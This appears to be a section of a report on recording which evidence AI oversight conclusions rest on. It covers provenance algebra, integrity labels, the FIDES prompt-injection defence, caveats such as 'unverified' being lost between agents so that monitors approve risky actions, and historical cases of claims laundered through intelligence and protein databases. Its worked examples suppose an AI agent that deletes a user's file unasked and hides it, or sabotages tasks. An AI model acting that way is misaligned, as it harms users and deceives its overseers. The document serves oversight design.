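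Recording human review also means monitoring the reviewers. The time someone spent on a transcript is useful evidence of whether they read it, but an employer could use the same data to judge their productivity. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveilling workers, and recommend logging access to the logs.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging but does not require a label on each claim. Ojewale and colleagues explain that Article 12 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article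 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, would apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so the current text may give a later date.

These articles would have little effect on most of the oversight work described so far, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include a developer's review of its own training transcripts. Even where they apply, they cover the recording of events and people's ability to intervene, not the basis of each claim in a report. A provider could log every call to a judge model, in line with Article 12, and still publish the resulting percentage without disclosing that a model produced it.

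## Working out what a conclusion rests on

A developer that logs every call to a judge model has most of what it needs to find out which of its conclusions depend on a judge model. It also needs a rule for passing the labels that mark this dependence from claims to the conclusions drawn from them.

### The weakest-link rule

The simplest propagation rule is to rank the methods and give each conclusion the lowest-ranked label among the claims it rests on. If model judgment ranks below deterministic check, a conclusion that combines a log lookup with a model judge's verdict gets the label "model judgment".

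Kenneth Biba worked out several versions of this rule in 1977 to protect important data on military computers from sabotage. Many harmless programs might read a database of transport routes, for example, but military planners would rely on it in an emergency, so only trustworthy programs should be able to change it. Biba gave every program and file an integrity level. In his "low-water mark" version, a program's level falls when it reads a file with a lower one:

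new level of the program = min(its old level, the file's level)

The program may then change only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that under this rule information cannot move from a low-level file to a higher-level one, however many programs handle it on the way.

Another of his versions keeps a record but blocks nothing. When a program changes a file, the file takes the lower of its own level and the program's, so its level shows the worst information that could have influenced it. This is the closest precedent for a method label, because it informs readers without stopping anyone from using the data.

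Under these rules, levels can fall but never rise. A program that reads one bad file can lose write access to the files it needs to change, and Biba saw no remedy except restarting the program.

For method labels, the rule also needs a ranking of the three methods, and the evidence on human and model judgment doesn't support a fixed ranking. A pipeline can avoid ranking them by labelling each conclusion with the set of methods behind it, such as {deterministic check, model judgment}. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar security label, which lists everyone who might have written a piece of data. Combining two pieces of data merges their lists. Lean's list of axioms is also a set of this kind.

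A set of claims doesn't show how they combine to support a conclusion, though. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives a database example in which two results have the same set of sources, r and s. The first result follows from r alone and the second from s alone. If s proves untrustworthy, only the first result still holds, but the set of sources isn't enough to tell the two results apart.

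### Multiplying and adding claims

Green and colleagues replace the set with an algebraic expression in which each starting claim has a letter. The expression multiplies the letters of claims that a step uses together, and adds the products for different ways of reaching the same conclusion. The two results above become 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. In 2r² + rs, two derivations use r twice and a third uses r with s. Setting s to zero leaves 2r² in the first expression but reduces the second to zero.

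A semiring is a set of values with addition and multiplication that follow the usual rules of arithmetic, but it need not have subtraction or division. Zero stands for a missing claim. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a derivation fails if any of its premises is missing. Adding zero changes nothing, so a failed derivation doesn't affect the others.

Suppose a pipeline concludes that an AI agent deleted a file the user had not asked it to delete. The conclusion draws on three claims:

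- a: a program finds the delete command in the log (deterministic check).
- b: a judge model reads the transcript and finds no request to delete the file (model judgment).
- c: a person reads the transcript without seeing the judge's verdict and finds no such request (human review).

The log record supports the conclusion together with either verdict, so the expression is ab + ac.

The removal test checks whether the conclusion would stand without any model judgment. It sets every letter that stands for a model's verdict to 0 and every other letter to 1. Here b is 0, and ab + ac becomes 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The conclusion still stands because of c, so it doesn't depend essentially on the judge. If nobody had reviewed the transcript, the expression would be ab, which becomes 0, and the conclusion would depend on the judge. A rule that took the lowest label among all the claims involved would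 label both versions "model judgment".

This answer assumes that the reviewer worked independently. If the reviewer read only a model's summary, s, the second derivation is acs, and the conclusion fails the test. A reviewer who saw the judge's verdict and then read the transcript is harder to classify, because the log can show that they opened both but not which one determined their decision. Under the cautious assumption that the review depends on the verdict, the expression is ab + abc, and the conclusion fails. A developer can run the test with and without this assumption and publish both results.

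Green and colleagues also proved that a system can compute the expression once and evaluate it later with any values a reader chooses, so readers can use the same record to answer several questions. The ratings and times below are invented.

| Question about ab + ac | Values | "Add" means | "Multiply" means | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it survive without models? | a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | Either | Both | Yes |
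| How many derivations does it have? | 1 for each claim | Add | Multiply | 2 |
| How good is the weakest link in its best derivation? | Ratings: a = 10, b = 6, c = 8 | Take the higher | Take the lower | 8 |
| How quickly could someone recheck it? | Minutes: a = 1, b = 2, c = 6 | Take the shorter | Add | 3 minutes |

The third row is the weakest-link rule with one improvement: a poor derivation no longer drags down a good one.

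If a, b and c have probabilities of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.9, putting those numbers straight into ab + ac gives 1.68, which is impossible for a probability. The correct figure is 0.97 if the three are independent. When two judges tend to make the same mistakes, working out the combined probability requires knowing how strongly their errors are correlated.

### Withdrawing conclusions when a judge fails

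The removal test also shows which conclusions to withdraw when a judge model turns out to be faulty. Green and colleagues developed their theory for a data-sharing system in which deleting a record had to remove the results that depended on it.

Suppose engineers find that version 3 of a judge misreads long transcripts. Verdicts b and d came from that version, and p is a rule that a program looked up in the company's policy.

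| Conclusion | Expression | With b and d set to zero | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a file without being asked | ab + ac | ac | Keep |
| The agent hid the deletion from the user | ad | 0 | Withdraw |
| The deletion broke company policy | p(ab + ac) | pac | Keep |
| The agent broke policy and hid it | p(ab + ac) × ad | 0 | Withdraw |

Nobody has to remember that the last conclusion used the second one, because its expression already contains d.

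A withdrawn conclusion has lost its recorded support, but it may still be true. *PACMI* (2026), which applies the same idea to the memory of AI agents, recommends keeping withdrawn records because they can still be used to answer questions about the past correctly. For example, an auditor may want to know what a developer believed on the day it released a model.

Long before language models, AI researchers built programs that track what a conclusion rests on. *MemShift* (2026) traces them to truth maintenance, a 1979 method that withdraws beliefs when their justifications fail. A 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it. For ab + ac, a belief that follows from a and b together or from a and c together, those sets are {a, b} and {a, c}.

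To find which conclusions depend on a faulty judge, the engineers have to remove all of its verdicts at once. If either of two verdicts from the same judge is enough to support a conclusion, removing only one won't change the conclusion, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in 50 simulations of a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong. A model answered yes-or-no questions from the facts, stored its answers and based later answers on them. The software corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. When the software corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the model got 90.7% of the affected questions right. Removing the outdated conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

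Most conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were still right. In one model's runs, only 682 of 2,630 needed to change. Chae and colleagues compared several ways of recording dependencies to see which would lead the software to the outdated conclusions:

- One method had a model note only the claims that materially supported each conclusion. At the greatest depth, following these notes reached half of all dependent conclusions but 95% to 100% of the outdated ones.
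- A random record with the same number of correct and incorrect links reached only about two-thirds of the outdated ones.
- Another method recorded a claim only if changing it alone would change the conclusion. If a conclusion needed any two of four facts and three were true, this method recorded nothing, so later corrections could go unnoticed.

The model's notes worked because they almost always contained enough claims to settle the conclusion by themselves. The software could then recalculate each suspect conclusion from all of its premises. So a partial record is enough to find what to recheck, at least with the simple rules in this experiment. It is less useful for proving that a conclusion doesn't depend on a model. If a record contains ab but omits ac, the removal test wrongly reports that the conclusion needs the judge. This error is on the cautious side, and someone can correct it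 by looking for another derivation.

Recording dependencies also saves work. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that writing down what each verdict rests on was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls. This held only to the extent that the writer had recorded the reasons.

A program should do the recalculation, because language models can be bad at it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models on a simple task: choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. All ten models chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the candidate's priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same because that candidate also had the highest score. They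 tended to drop a conclusion when it lost one of its supports, even if another remained.

Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. These were small open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the best current models probably do better. But a program can evaluate ab + ac without errors, so there is little reason to use a model for this.

### Absences and counts

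The conclusion "There was no sabotage in these 10,000 transcripts" depends on every verdict. Its expression is the product n₁ × n₂ × … × n₁₀₀₀₀, with one letter for each verdict, so setting any letter to zero makes the whole product zero. This is correct because a single unread transcript could contain the sabotage.

The conclusion still rests on the judge after a human spot-check. If people read 300 of the transcripts and also find nothing, 300 of the letters become sums such as (n₁ + h₁), where h₁ is a human verdict. The other 9,700 letters still stand for the judge's verdicts alone.

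The human verdicts support a weaker conclusion by themselves. If 1% of the transcripts contained sabotage, a random sample of 300 would include at least one case about 95% of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, provided the readers would have recognised sabotage. This conclusion passes the removal test, although nearly 100 transcripts could still contain sabotage. A developer could publish both claims, each with its own label.

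Negation can make the removal test dangerously wrong. Suppose a pipeline stores only the judge's flags and reports "no sabotage" when a search finds none. Removing a faulty judge's verdicts deletes its flags, so the pipeline reports "no sabotage". The original theory covers only "positive" queries, in which adding facts can never remove a result. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (2011) examines the problems with extending the theory to subtraction, and *ProvSQL* (2025), a system for tracking provenance in databases, needs a richer algebra to handle it. A pipeline can avoid the problem more simply by having the judge store a verdict for every transcript it reads, including explicit "no sabotage" verdicts, so that a missing verdict counts as missing evidence.

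*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) provides a different extension for counts. Suppose a judge flags 12 transcripts and people independently find sabotage in five of them. Removing the judge changes the count rather than making it true or false. If the system keeps a separate expression for each of the 12 cases instead of storing only the total, it can recalculate the count as five. Without the judge, the evidence still supports the conclusion that at least five transcripts contain sabotage, but not that 12 do.

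The original algebra can express majority votes. If x, y and z are three judges' verdicts, a majority decision is xy + xz + yz. The decision still stands if any one verdict is set to zero, but not if two are. If all three judges come from the same model family and share a fault, the developer should set x, y and z to zero together.

### Why labels sink to the lowest level

These calculations require knowing which claims each step used. That is often easy to establish for code, but a language model's output may depend on anything in its context. According to *Kairos* (2026), a security system for AI agents, tracking individual values through a model's inference remains an open problem. The cautious assumption is that the output depends on everything the model read.

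The cautious rule makes labels much less informative. Suppose a model reads 50 claims and writes a report with 20 conclusions. Every conclusion gets the product of all 50 letters. If the judge behind one claim proves faulty, the removal test withdraws the whole report, including conclusions that did not depend on that claim.

Security researchers call this label creep. In early secrecy systems, for example, if someone writing a top-secret briefing looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became top secret too.

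Costa and colleagues measured how much label creep limits an AI agent. Their labels mark data as trusted or untrusted to protect agents from prompt injection. Once an ordinary agent reads an untrusted email, everything in its context becomes untrusted, and a security policy stops it from taking consequential actions. They built FIDES, an agent that limits the spread of labels, and tested it and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when not under attack.

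| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without the policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with the policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with the policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy stopped every real attack in the benchmark, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without it. But it also blocked most of the ordinary agent's banking and Slack tasks. FIDES recovered some of them. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel, where the policy rarely blocked tasks and GPT-4o struggled with the extra machinery. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Some of the remaining losses were intended, because several banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

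### Keeping claims apart

FIDES limits label creep by hiding data from the model. It works in three steps:

1. When a tool returns data with a worse label than the agent's context, the software stores the data and shows the model only a name for it, such as `#read_emails_0`.
2. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the data, so its own context stays trusted.
3. If the model needs to know something about the data, it can ask a separate model with no access to tools. The software can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no.

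An oversight pipeline could separate claims in the same way. Code could give the report-writing model only the claims relevant to one conclusion, then clear its context before the next. Each conclusion would depend on a handful of claims instead of all 50. The model might miss connections between claims it never saw together, so this works best for narrow conclusions.

The yes-or-no format carries over less well to oversight. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted data, because an attacker can do little with a single bit. That makes sense for prompt injection, where the danger is a hidden instruction. In oversight, that bit may be the whole finding, and a judge that answers "no" to "Did the model sabotage this task?" can be just as wrong as one that writes a paragraph.

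Another remedy is selective propagation, which keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes influence-based propagation as a way to tackle label creep. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the influential messages and then generates the response again from those alone. The second run is essential because the model never sees the other messages, so the new response can't draw on them directly.

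A model's own account of which inputs it used is much weaker evidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, notes that letting a model handle the labels gives weaker guarantees than tracking them with code. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running AI agents, never drops a label just because the model appears not to have used part of its context.

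Even with a second run, the omitted material may have affected which messages the method selected. *SPA* (2026), another security system, handles this kind of influence by labelling decisions as well as data. If untrusted data determines whether a step runs, SPA treats the step's output as untrusted too.

The same issue arises when people read only the transcripts that a judge scored highly. Under *SPA*'s rule, every human verdict would inherit the judge's label. The rule is too strict for a single confirmed case of sabotage, which is valid however it was found, but right for the claim that sabotage is rare. A pipeline can handle both by giving the judge's selection its own letter and including that letter only in conclusions about the whole collection.

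### Upgrading a label after a check

Labels would be more useful if a good check could raise them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for AI agents with an explicit step, called "endorse", that raises the label on a piece of data without changing the data. The step has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached it, so an attacker can't steer the program into upgrading malicious data.

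A conclusion should not count as checked just because a model has processed it further. *SPA* treats a model's summary of an untrusted email as untrusted, however well written it is. An oversight pipeline needs the same rule, because a second model may restate a judge's hesitant guess confidently without adding any evidence.

When a person confirms a judge's verdict, the pipeline should add a derivation rather than replace the label. The expression b becomes b + c, where b is the judge's verdict and c is the person's own reading of the transcript. Replacing "model judgment" with "human review" would erase the judge's verdict and hide reviews that added nothing. If the reviewer only approved the verdict, the new term is bc, and b + bc is still zero when b is set to zero.

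### A framework modelled on hadith transmission

The removal test treats every judge the same, no matter how often it has been right. Hadith scholars used an older method of tracking claims that took each source's reliability into account. After the Prophet Muhammad died in 632, reports of his words passed through long chains of people, and some of the reports were mistaken or invented. The scholars recorded the chain behind each report and graded every person in it for honesty and accuracy.

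Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, published a framework in July that applies this method to AI pipelines. The "narrators" are the sources, programs, models and people that handle a claim. Each gets one of four grades (reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected), with a separate grade for each subject. A new model version starts without a grade. The framework has three main rules:

- **Weakest link.** A chain gets the grade of its worst narrator. If a step is missing from the record, the chain can't rise above "weak".
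- **Corroboration.** A claim can rise in grade if independent chains support it. At least one of them must meet a minimum grade, so any number of weak chains can't make a claim trustworthy.
- **Content check.** A separate program compares the claim with what the knowledge base already contains and returns "consistent", "contradiction" or "unverifiable".

The chain's grade and the content check together determine what happens to a claim. If a claim from a reliable chain is consistent with the knowledge base, the system serves it to users. If it contradicts the knowledge base, a person reviews it. Raja considers this the most informative case, because either the world has changed or the knowledge base has a hidden error. The system rejects any claim from a rejected narrator, whatever its content.

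In the earlier table's weakest-link arithmetic, "add" takes the better of two derivations, so a claim supported by two acceptable chains is rated acceptable. Raja's corroboration rule can rate the claim higher than either chain. This is reasonable only if the chains are likely to contain different mistakes. The software therefore checks whether they share a narrator, a model family or an original source, but two textbooks that repeat the same old error would still pass.

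Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims that a model had extracted from physics textbooks. The test software randomly assigned each claim a program that had supposedly extracted its text and a model that had supposedly processed it. It then corrupted some of the claims, for example by swapping digits, reversing signs or dropping the word "not". The framework had to infer the narrators' grades from 30% of the claims, without the list of corruptions.

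| Narrator | Designed fault rate | Grade the framework assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Newer text extractor | 1% | Reliable |
| Better processing model | 2% | Acceptable |
| Worse processing model | 15% | Rejected in 49 of 50 cases, weak in one |
| Older text extractor | 18% | None |

The framework recovered three of the four grades and missed the least reliable narrator, the older extractor. Raja says this extractor handled too few claims in any subject to earn a grade. But Raja also says the software chose between the variants with equal probability, which should have given the older extractor about half the claims. Given the fault rates, an even split would corrupt about 17% of claims, close to the 16% Raja found among claims served without chain grading. The cause may lie elsewhere in the grading process. Whatever the cause, a missing grade should prompt someone to investigate the narrator.

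The weakest-link rule rejected all 4,057 claims whose chains included a rejected narrator, 29% of the claims in the evaluation. Most of them were probably uncorrupted, since the designed fault rates imply that about 70% would be even if every one had also passed through the older extractor. A grade describes a narrator's record, so rejecting claims by grade discards many correct ones along with the bad.

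None of the claims the framework served were corrupted, but it served at most 4.8% of all claims in the main comparison. The share was this low because the content check, which mostly compared words, returned "unverifiable" for most ordinary prose. The framework sends such claims to human review unless their chains are fully reliable, and there were far more of them than the review budget allowed. Other settings raised the share served to 10%, but the framework then recovered at most two of the four grades.

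Raja could not show that the framework beats the usual practice of filtering claims by a model's stated confidence. A fair comparison requires both methods to serve the same share of claims, and the framework never reached 20%, the lowest target. The confidence scores were also artificial and almost unrelated to whether a claim was corrupted, and the test assumed that human reviewers never made mistakes.

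Raja tested corroboration separately because the main collection contained too few matching claims. Corroboration raised the grade in all 603 pairs of matching Wikipedia sentences and all 104 pairs from two physics textbooks. On the Wikipedia material, the software correctly did not raise the grade in eight cases designed to fail, such as chains from the same model family. Raja ran no such cases on the textbooks. In both tests, Raja had assigned the weak grades artificially.

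Raja most wants a better content check, possibly one that uses a language model. That would probably let the framework serve many more claims, but the check's verdict would then be a premise for serving each of them. If k is the model's verdict on a claim's content, the decision to serve the claim is written as k(ab + ac). The removal test reduces this expression to zero even when a person has confirmed the claim itself.

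## How labels are lost as claims are passed on

A propagation rule can combine only the labels that reach it. People and programs usually pass a claim on by restating it, and the restatement can easily leave out how the claim was established. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) formally defines the result, in which a weakly supported statement goes through a tool, an interface or a model and is then treated as strongly supported, although the inferences behind it are the same. This problem is much older than AI agents, and two of the best-documented cases come from government intelligence and biology.

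### A tanker truck and 500 tonnes of chemical agent

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and had stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it within the past year. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee traced this judgment back through the earlier ones it largely rested on:

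1. Analysts took the presence of a specific tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Largely from this, they assessed that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in spring 2002.
3. Largely from that, they concluded that Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical agent again.

The first two judgments were hedged, but the estimate did not state that the third depended on them. After the invasion, inspectors found no such stockpile.

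The committee called this "layering", meaning building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new reporting. It accepted that analysts often have to work this way, but said they must carry the accumulated uncertainty forward. If the analysts had been 70% sure of each step, assuming the one before it was right, the chance that all three were right would have been about 34%. Someone who saw only the last step would have put it at 70%.

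The way the agencies wrote the estimate made layering more likely. The officials in charge had less than three weeks to write it and started from the wording of existing papers. The managers who approved intelligence products often did not read the raw reports behind them, so their approval was a human review of other people's conclusions.

Congress responded in December 2004 with a law that set standards for intelligence analysis, and the Director of National Intelligence issued two directives on the subject in 2007. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and to explain the uncertainty in their main judgments. Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources and describe what affects the sources' credibility.

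The requirement to separate intelligence from judgment is close to a method label. But neither directive requires that distinction to carry over when an analyst cites an earlier assessment, so a reader may still have to follow the citations through several documents to discover that the conclusion depends on one truck.

### Wrong names copied between protein databases

In biology, software passes on most claims. Laboratories can read the sequences of far more proteins than they can test, so a program typically looks for a similar protein in a database and copies its description to the new entry. Another program may later copy from that entry. Evidence codes like the Gene Ontology's can mark a description as a copy, but many entries had none.

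Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often the descriptions were wrong. They chose 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose functions were well established by experiment. They then collected 7,255 entries that four public databases had assigned to those functions, and asked four questions about each:

1. Does the sequence match the pattern of the superfamily, the wider group of related enzymes?
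2. Does it match the pattern of the specific family?
3. Does it contain the amino acids that the reaction needs?
4. Does it match the family closely enough to pass a cut-off set for that family?

An entry that failed any of these tests counted as wrong. In the three databases that relied mainly on automatic annotation, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63% across the six superfamilies. In Swiss-Prot, whose curators check entries by hand, the rate was close to 0% for most families. The tests seem reliable, because they had correctly classified 26 of the 27 proteins that laboratories later characterised.

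The errors became more common over time. Almost none of the relevant sequences submitted to the largest database in 1993 were labelled with the wrong function, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. Copying probably explains part of this. For example, one entry was named "mandelate racemase" although its sequence fitted a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase, and eleven very similar entries had the same wrong name. But Schnoes and colleagues had to infer the copying from such patterns, because the database did not record how each entry got its description.

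In about 85% of the errors, the entry was more specific than the evidence allowed. Typically, the evidence showed which superfamily a protein belonged to, but the entry named one particular reaction. An oversight pipeline can make the same mistake if one step reports that a model mentioned a grader and a later step reports that the model tried to deceive the grader.

Dropping a single word from a name sometimes made database entries misleading. Pfam, a catalogue of the regions that make up proteins, used the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for regions found in enzymes with many different functions. Other databases copied the name without the word "domain", so their entries appeared to describe an enzyme that performs both reactions, though no enzyme in that superfamily does. Schnoes and colleagues left these entries out of their error rates.

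Errors also persisted. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the entries they had found to be wrong, 96% had the same description as before and only three had been corrected. Each description in the database belongs to whoever submitted it, so the staff usually cannot fix an error, and nobody can notify the owners of copies whose origin is unknown.

These rates do not apply to proteins in general. Schnoes and colleagues chose superfamilies whose members look alike but catalyse different reactions, which are harder than usual to annotate by similarity. Later work still points the same way:

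- *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* reports laboratory tests of 122 sequences from a single class of enzymes. Its estimate is that at least 78% of the class may have the wrong label, though this figure extends the laboratory results by computer analysis.
- *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* describes an error from the 1990s whose effects lasted more than 20 years.
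- Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, examined what curators changed in ten bacterial genomes. On average, about 13% of the proteins in a genome got a new name that changed what it said about their function. Some of these changes filled in a blank or made a vague name more precise, so 13% is not an error rate.

Bell, Collison and Lord found in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?* (2013) that entries in the UniProt database heavily reused one another's sentences, often without indicating where they came from. Goudey, Geard and colleagues explain in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (2022) that an error may need correcting in many records and several databases at once, which is hard when nobody has documented the links between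 them.

One remedy is to copy a claim only if it has a suitable label. *CyanoCyc cyanobacterial web portal* describes a collection of cyanobacteria databases in which software copies a description from one gene to another only if the source entry has a non-computational evidence code or credits a curator. The two genes must also be closely similar in sequence and length, with only one candidate match. The software keeps the old description in the gene's history so users can see what was replaced. An oversight pipeline could similarly build findings only on labeled claims. The copy would need its own label, though, because an experiment on one protein is only indirect evidence about another.

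### Five language models in a row

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, November 2026) tested whether attaching such information helps when language models pass claims on. It used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Five agents in turn had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although none received any new evidence to verify it with.

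Cao and Dou tested two arrangements. In one, a single model ran all five stages, and they repeated this with each of five models. In the other, Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite ran one stage each, in that order. They ran both arrangements in a text-only version and a structured version. In the text-only version, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the structured version, each agent received a record containing the claim, its support status, source, history and any evidence, and had to return the claim and these details in named fields.

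| After the fifth stage | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original claim | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Original claim plus new information | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contradicts the original claim | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Share of statements that are unsupported additions | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

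The differences are very large, but it is unclear how much the labels contributed to them. The text-only agents had to write a summary, while the others had to fill in a form with a field for the claim, which is easiest to do by copying the claim. They seem to have done this, since the measured distance in meaning between the output and the original was 0.000 in the first three stages of the mixed sequence, which suggests that the wording barely changed. A form without status, source or history might have worked just as well.

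Cao and Dou did not test such a form and recommend that future work examine each component separately. Oversight pipelines usually have to condense and combine claims, so if the record helps only when models copy claims, it will help much less when they write a report.

The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Today's best models would probably change the claims less, even without a record. The low figure for the mixed sequence may be due more to one model than to the mixing. At Mistral's stage, the share of text-only outputs that kept their original meaning fell from 79.27% to 41.60%. Cao and Dou never changed the order, so they could not tell whether the cause was Mistral itself, its position, or what the earlier models had done to the text.

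The figures for meaning rest on a model's judgments. A small language model judged whether each output implied the original claim and whether the original implied the output. Cao and Dou set its cut-offs using 145 examples that another model had labelled and a person had then corrected, so the person was not blind to the model's labels.

### How much of the record survived

A program checked whether each output preserved the record. An output passed only if it was in the right format, contained a claim, and had the correct status, source, evidence and history.

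| Stage | One model throughout | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.51% | 100% (Qwen) |
| 2 | 84.32% | 100% (Gemma) |
| 3 | 91.92% | 99.67% (Llama) |
| 4 | 93.57% | 64.60% (Mistral) |
| 5 | 91.45% | 99.93% (Granite) |

Each figure covers only one stage, because the program compared each agent's output with the record that agent was given. Granite could therefore score 99.93% immediately after Mistral had failed on more than a third of the records. Cao and Dou point out that a high score at the last stage does not mean the record stayed intact through the whole chain.

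If losses at each stage were independent, the share of single-model runs that passed at every stage would be:

0.9051 × 0.8432 × 0.9192 × 0.9357 × 0.9145 ≈ 0.60

This 60% is only an illustration, because the same claims may cause failures at every stage. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 84% of runs would have passed every stage, and if they never overlapped, 52% would have. In the mixed sequence, nearly all the failures were Mistral's, so the share must be about 64% however much they overlapped. These calculations count any failure as a loss, including a formatting error or a wrong stage count, so the "unsupported" status itself may have survived more often.

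At Mistral's stage, 95.80% of outputs kept the meaning of the claim, but only 64.60% kept the full record. An unsupported claim can therefore be passed on with its meaning intact but without its warning.

The safest way to prevent this is to have software both write the record and attach it to whatever the model returns. This works as long as the model takes in one claim and returns one claim. If it merges several claims, label creep comes back.

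### What happens to the word "unverified"

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) followed one label through more ordinary handoffs, with no attacker involved. An AI agent proposed an action, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, and a monitoring model decided whether to allow it. The proposal came with a note such as "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". Other models then summarised the note or shortened it for storage in the agent's memory.

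Summaries stated the authorisation as a fact in 10% to 13% of 60 cases, and most of these came from the smallest of the five models. Shortened memory notes lost the authorisation's status far more often, in 36% to 90% of cases depending on the model. Monitors that had responded to the warning approved many more risky actions once it was gone.

The measured loss depended on how it was measured. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 produced the figures above and agreed closely with each other. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, rated 75% of the same summaries as having lost the status. A text search for the original marker also overstated the loss, because it missed paraphrases such as "this has not been verified". By that measure, 60% to 100% of the memory notes had lost the status.

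Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, but this is not enough if a model rewrites that data. Hu gave two models the same information as ordinary prose and as JSON, a text format with named fields, and asked them to summarise it. The table shows how often the models kept the status attached to the claim, with a range where the two judges differed.

| Model writing the summary | Status given in prose | Status given in a JSON field |
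|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20–25% | 85–88% |

A developer who tested only Qwen would conclude that JSON solves the problem, but tests on Llama alone would suggest that JSON causes it. A pipeline therefore needs retesting whenever someone replaces a model.

A label can also be kept but put in the wrong place. When Hu used a better summariser in a full pipeline, 98% of notes kept the wording of the status, up from 59%, but monitors still approved many risky actions. The summary often stated the authorisation first and put the caveat at the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." A reader of that note could easily miss what had not been verified.

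*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss when an agent passes on a decision. An agent that almost chose a different tool sends the same command as one that was certain, so the next agent cannot tell whether the choice was close. The paper proposes passing on part of the model's internal state, because a single confidence score does not show where the doubt came from. Another model might use that state, but a human overseer could not read it, so it could only supplement a written label.

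### Errors that change form

Missing labels matter more when the claims are wrong. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that small errors could grow into a false consensus among cooperating agents, and that tracking which messages came from which helped contain them. A single score does not always show the overall effect. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a study of agents that see all earlier outputs, scores for made-up content could fall while accuracy also dropped slightly, according to Cao and Dou's summary.

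Whether an error grows or shrinks depends on how each agent responds to it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured these responses separately and used them to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of workflow. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results (1 is a perfect ordering), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model. Developers may be able to find the weak step in a pipeline the same way, without testing every combination of steps.

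Singh and Pawar (2026) show in *The Hallucination Snowball* why errors are worth catching early. In their pipeline, one agent extracts figures from company filings, a second analyses them, a third writes a report and a fourth reviews it. In one example, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems. The reviewer has no access to the filings and can check only whether the report is consistent, so it approves the report.

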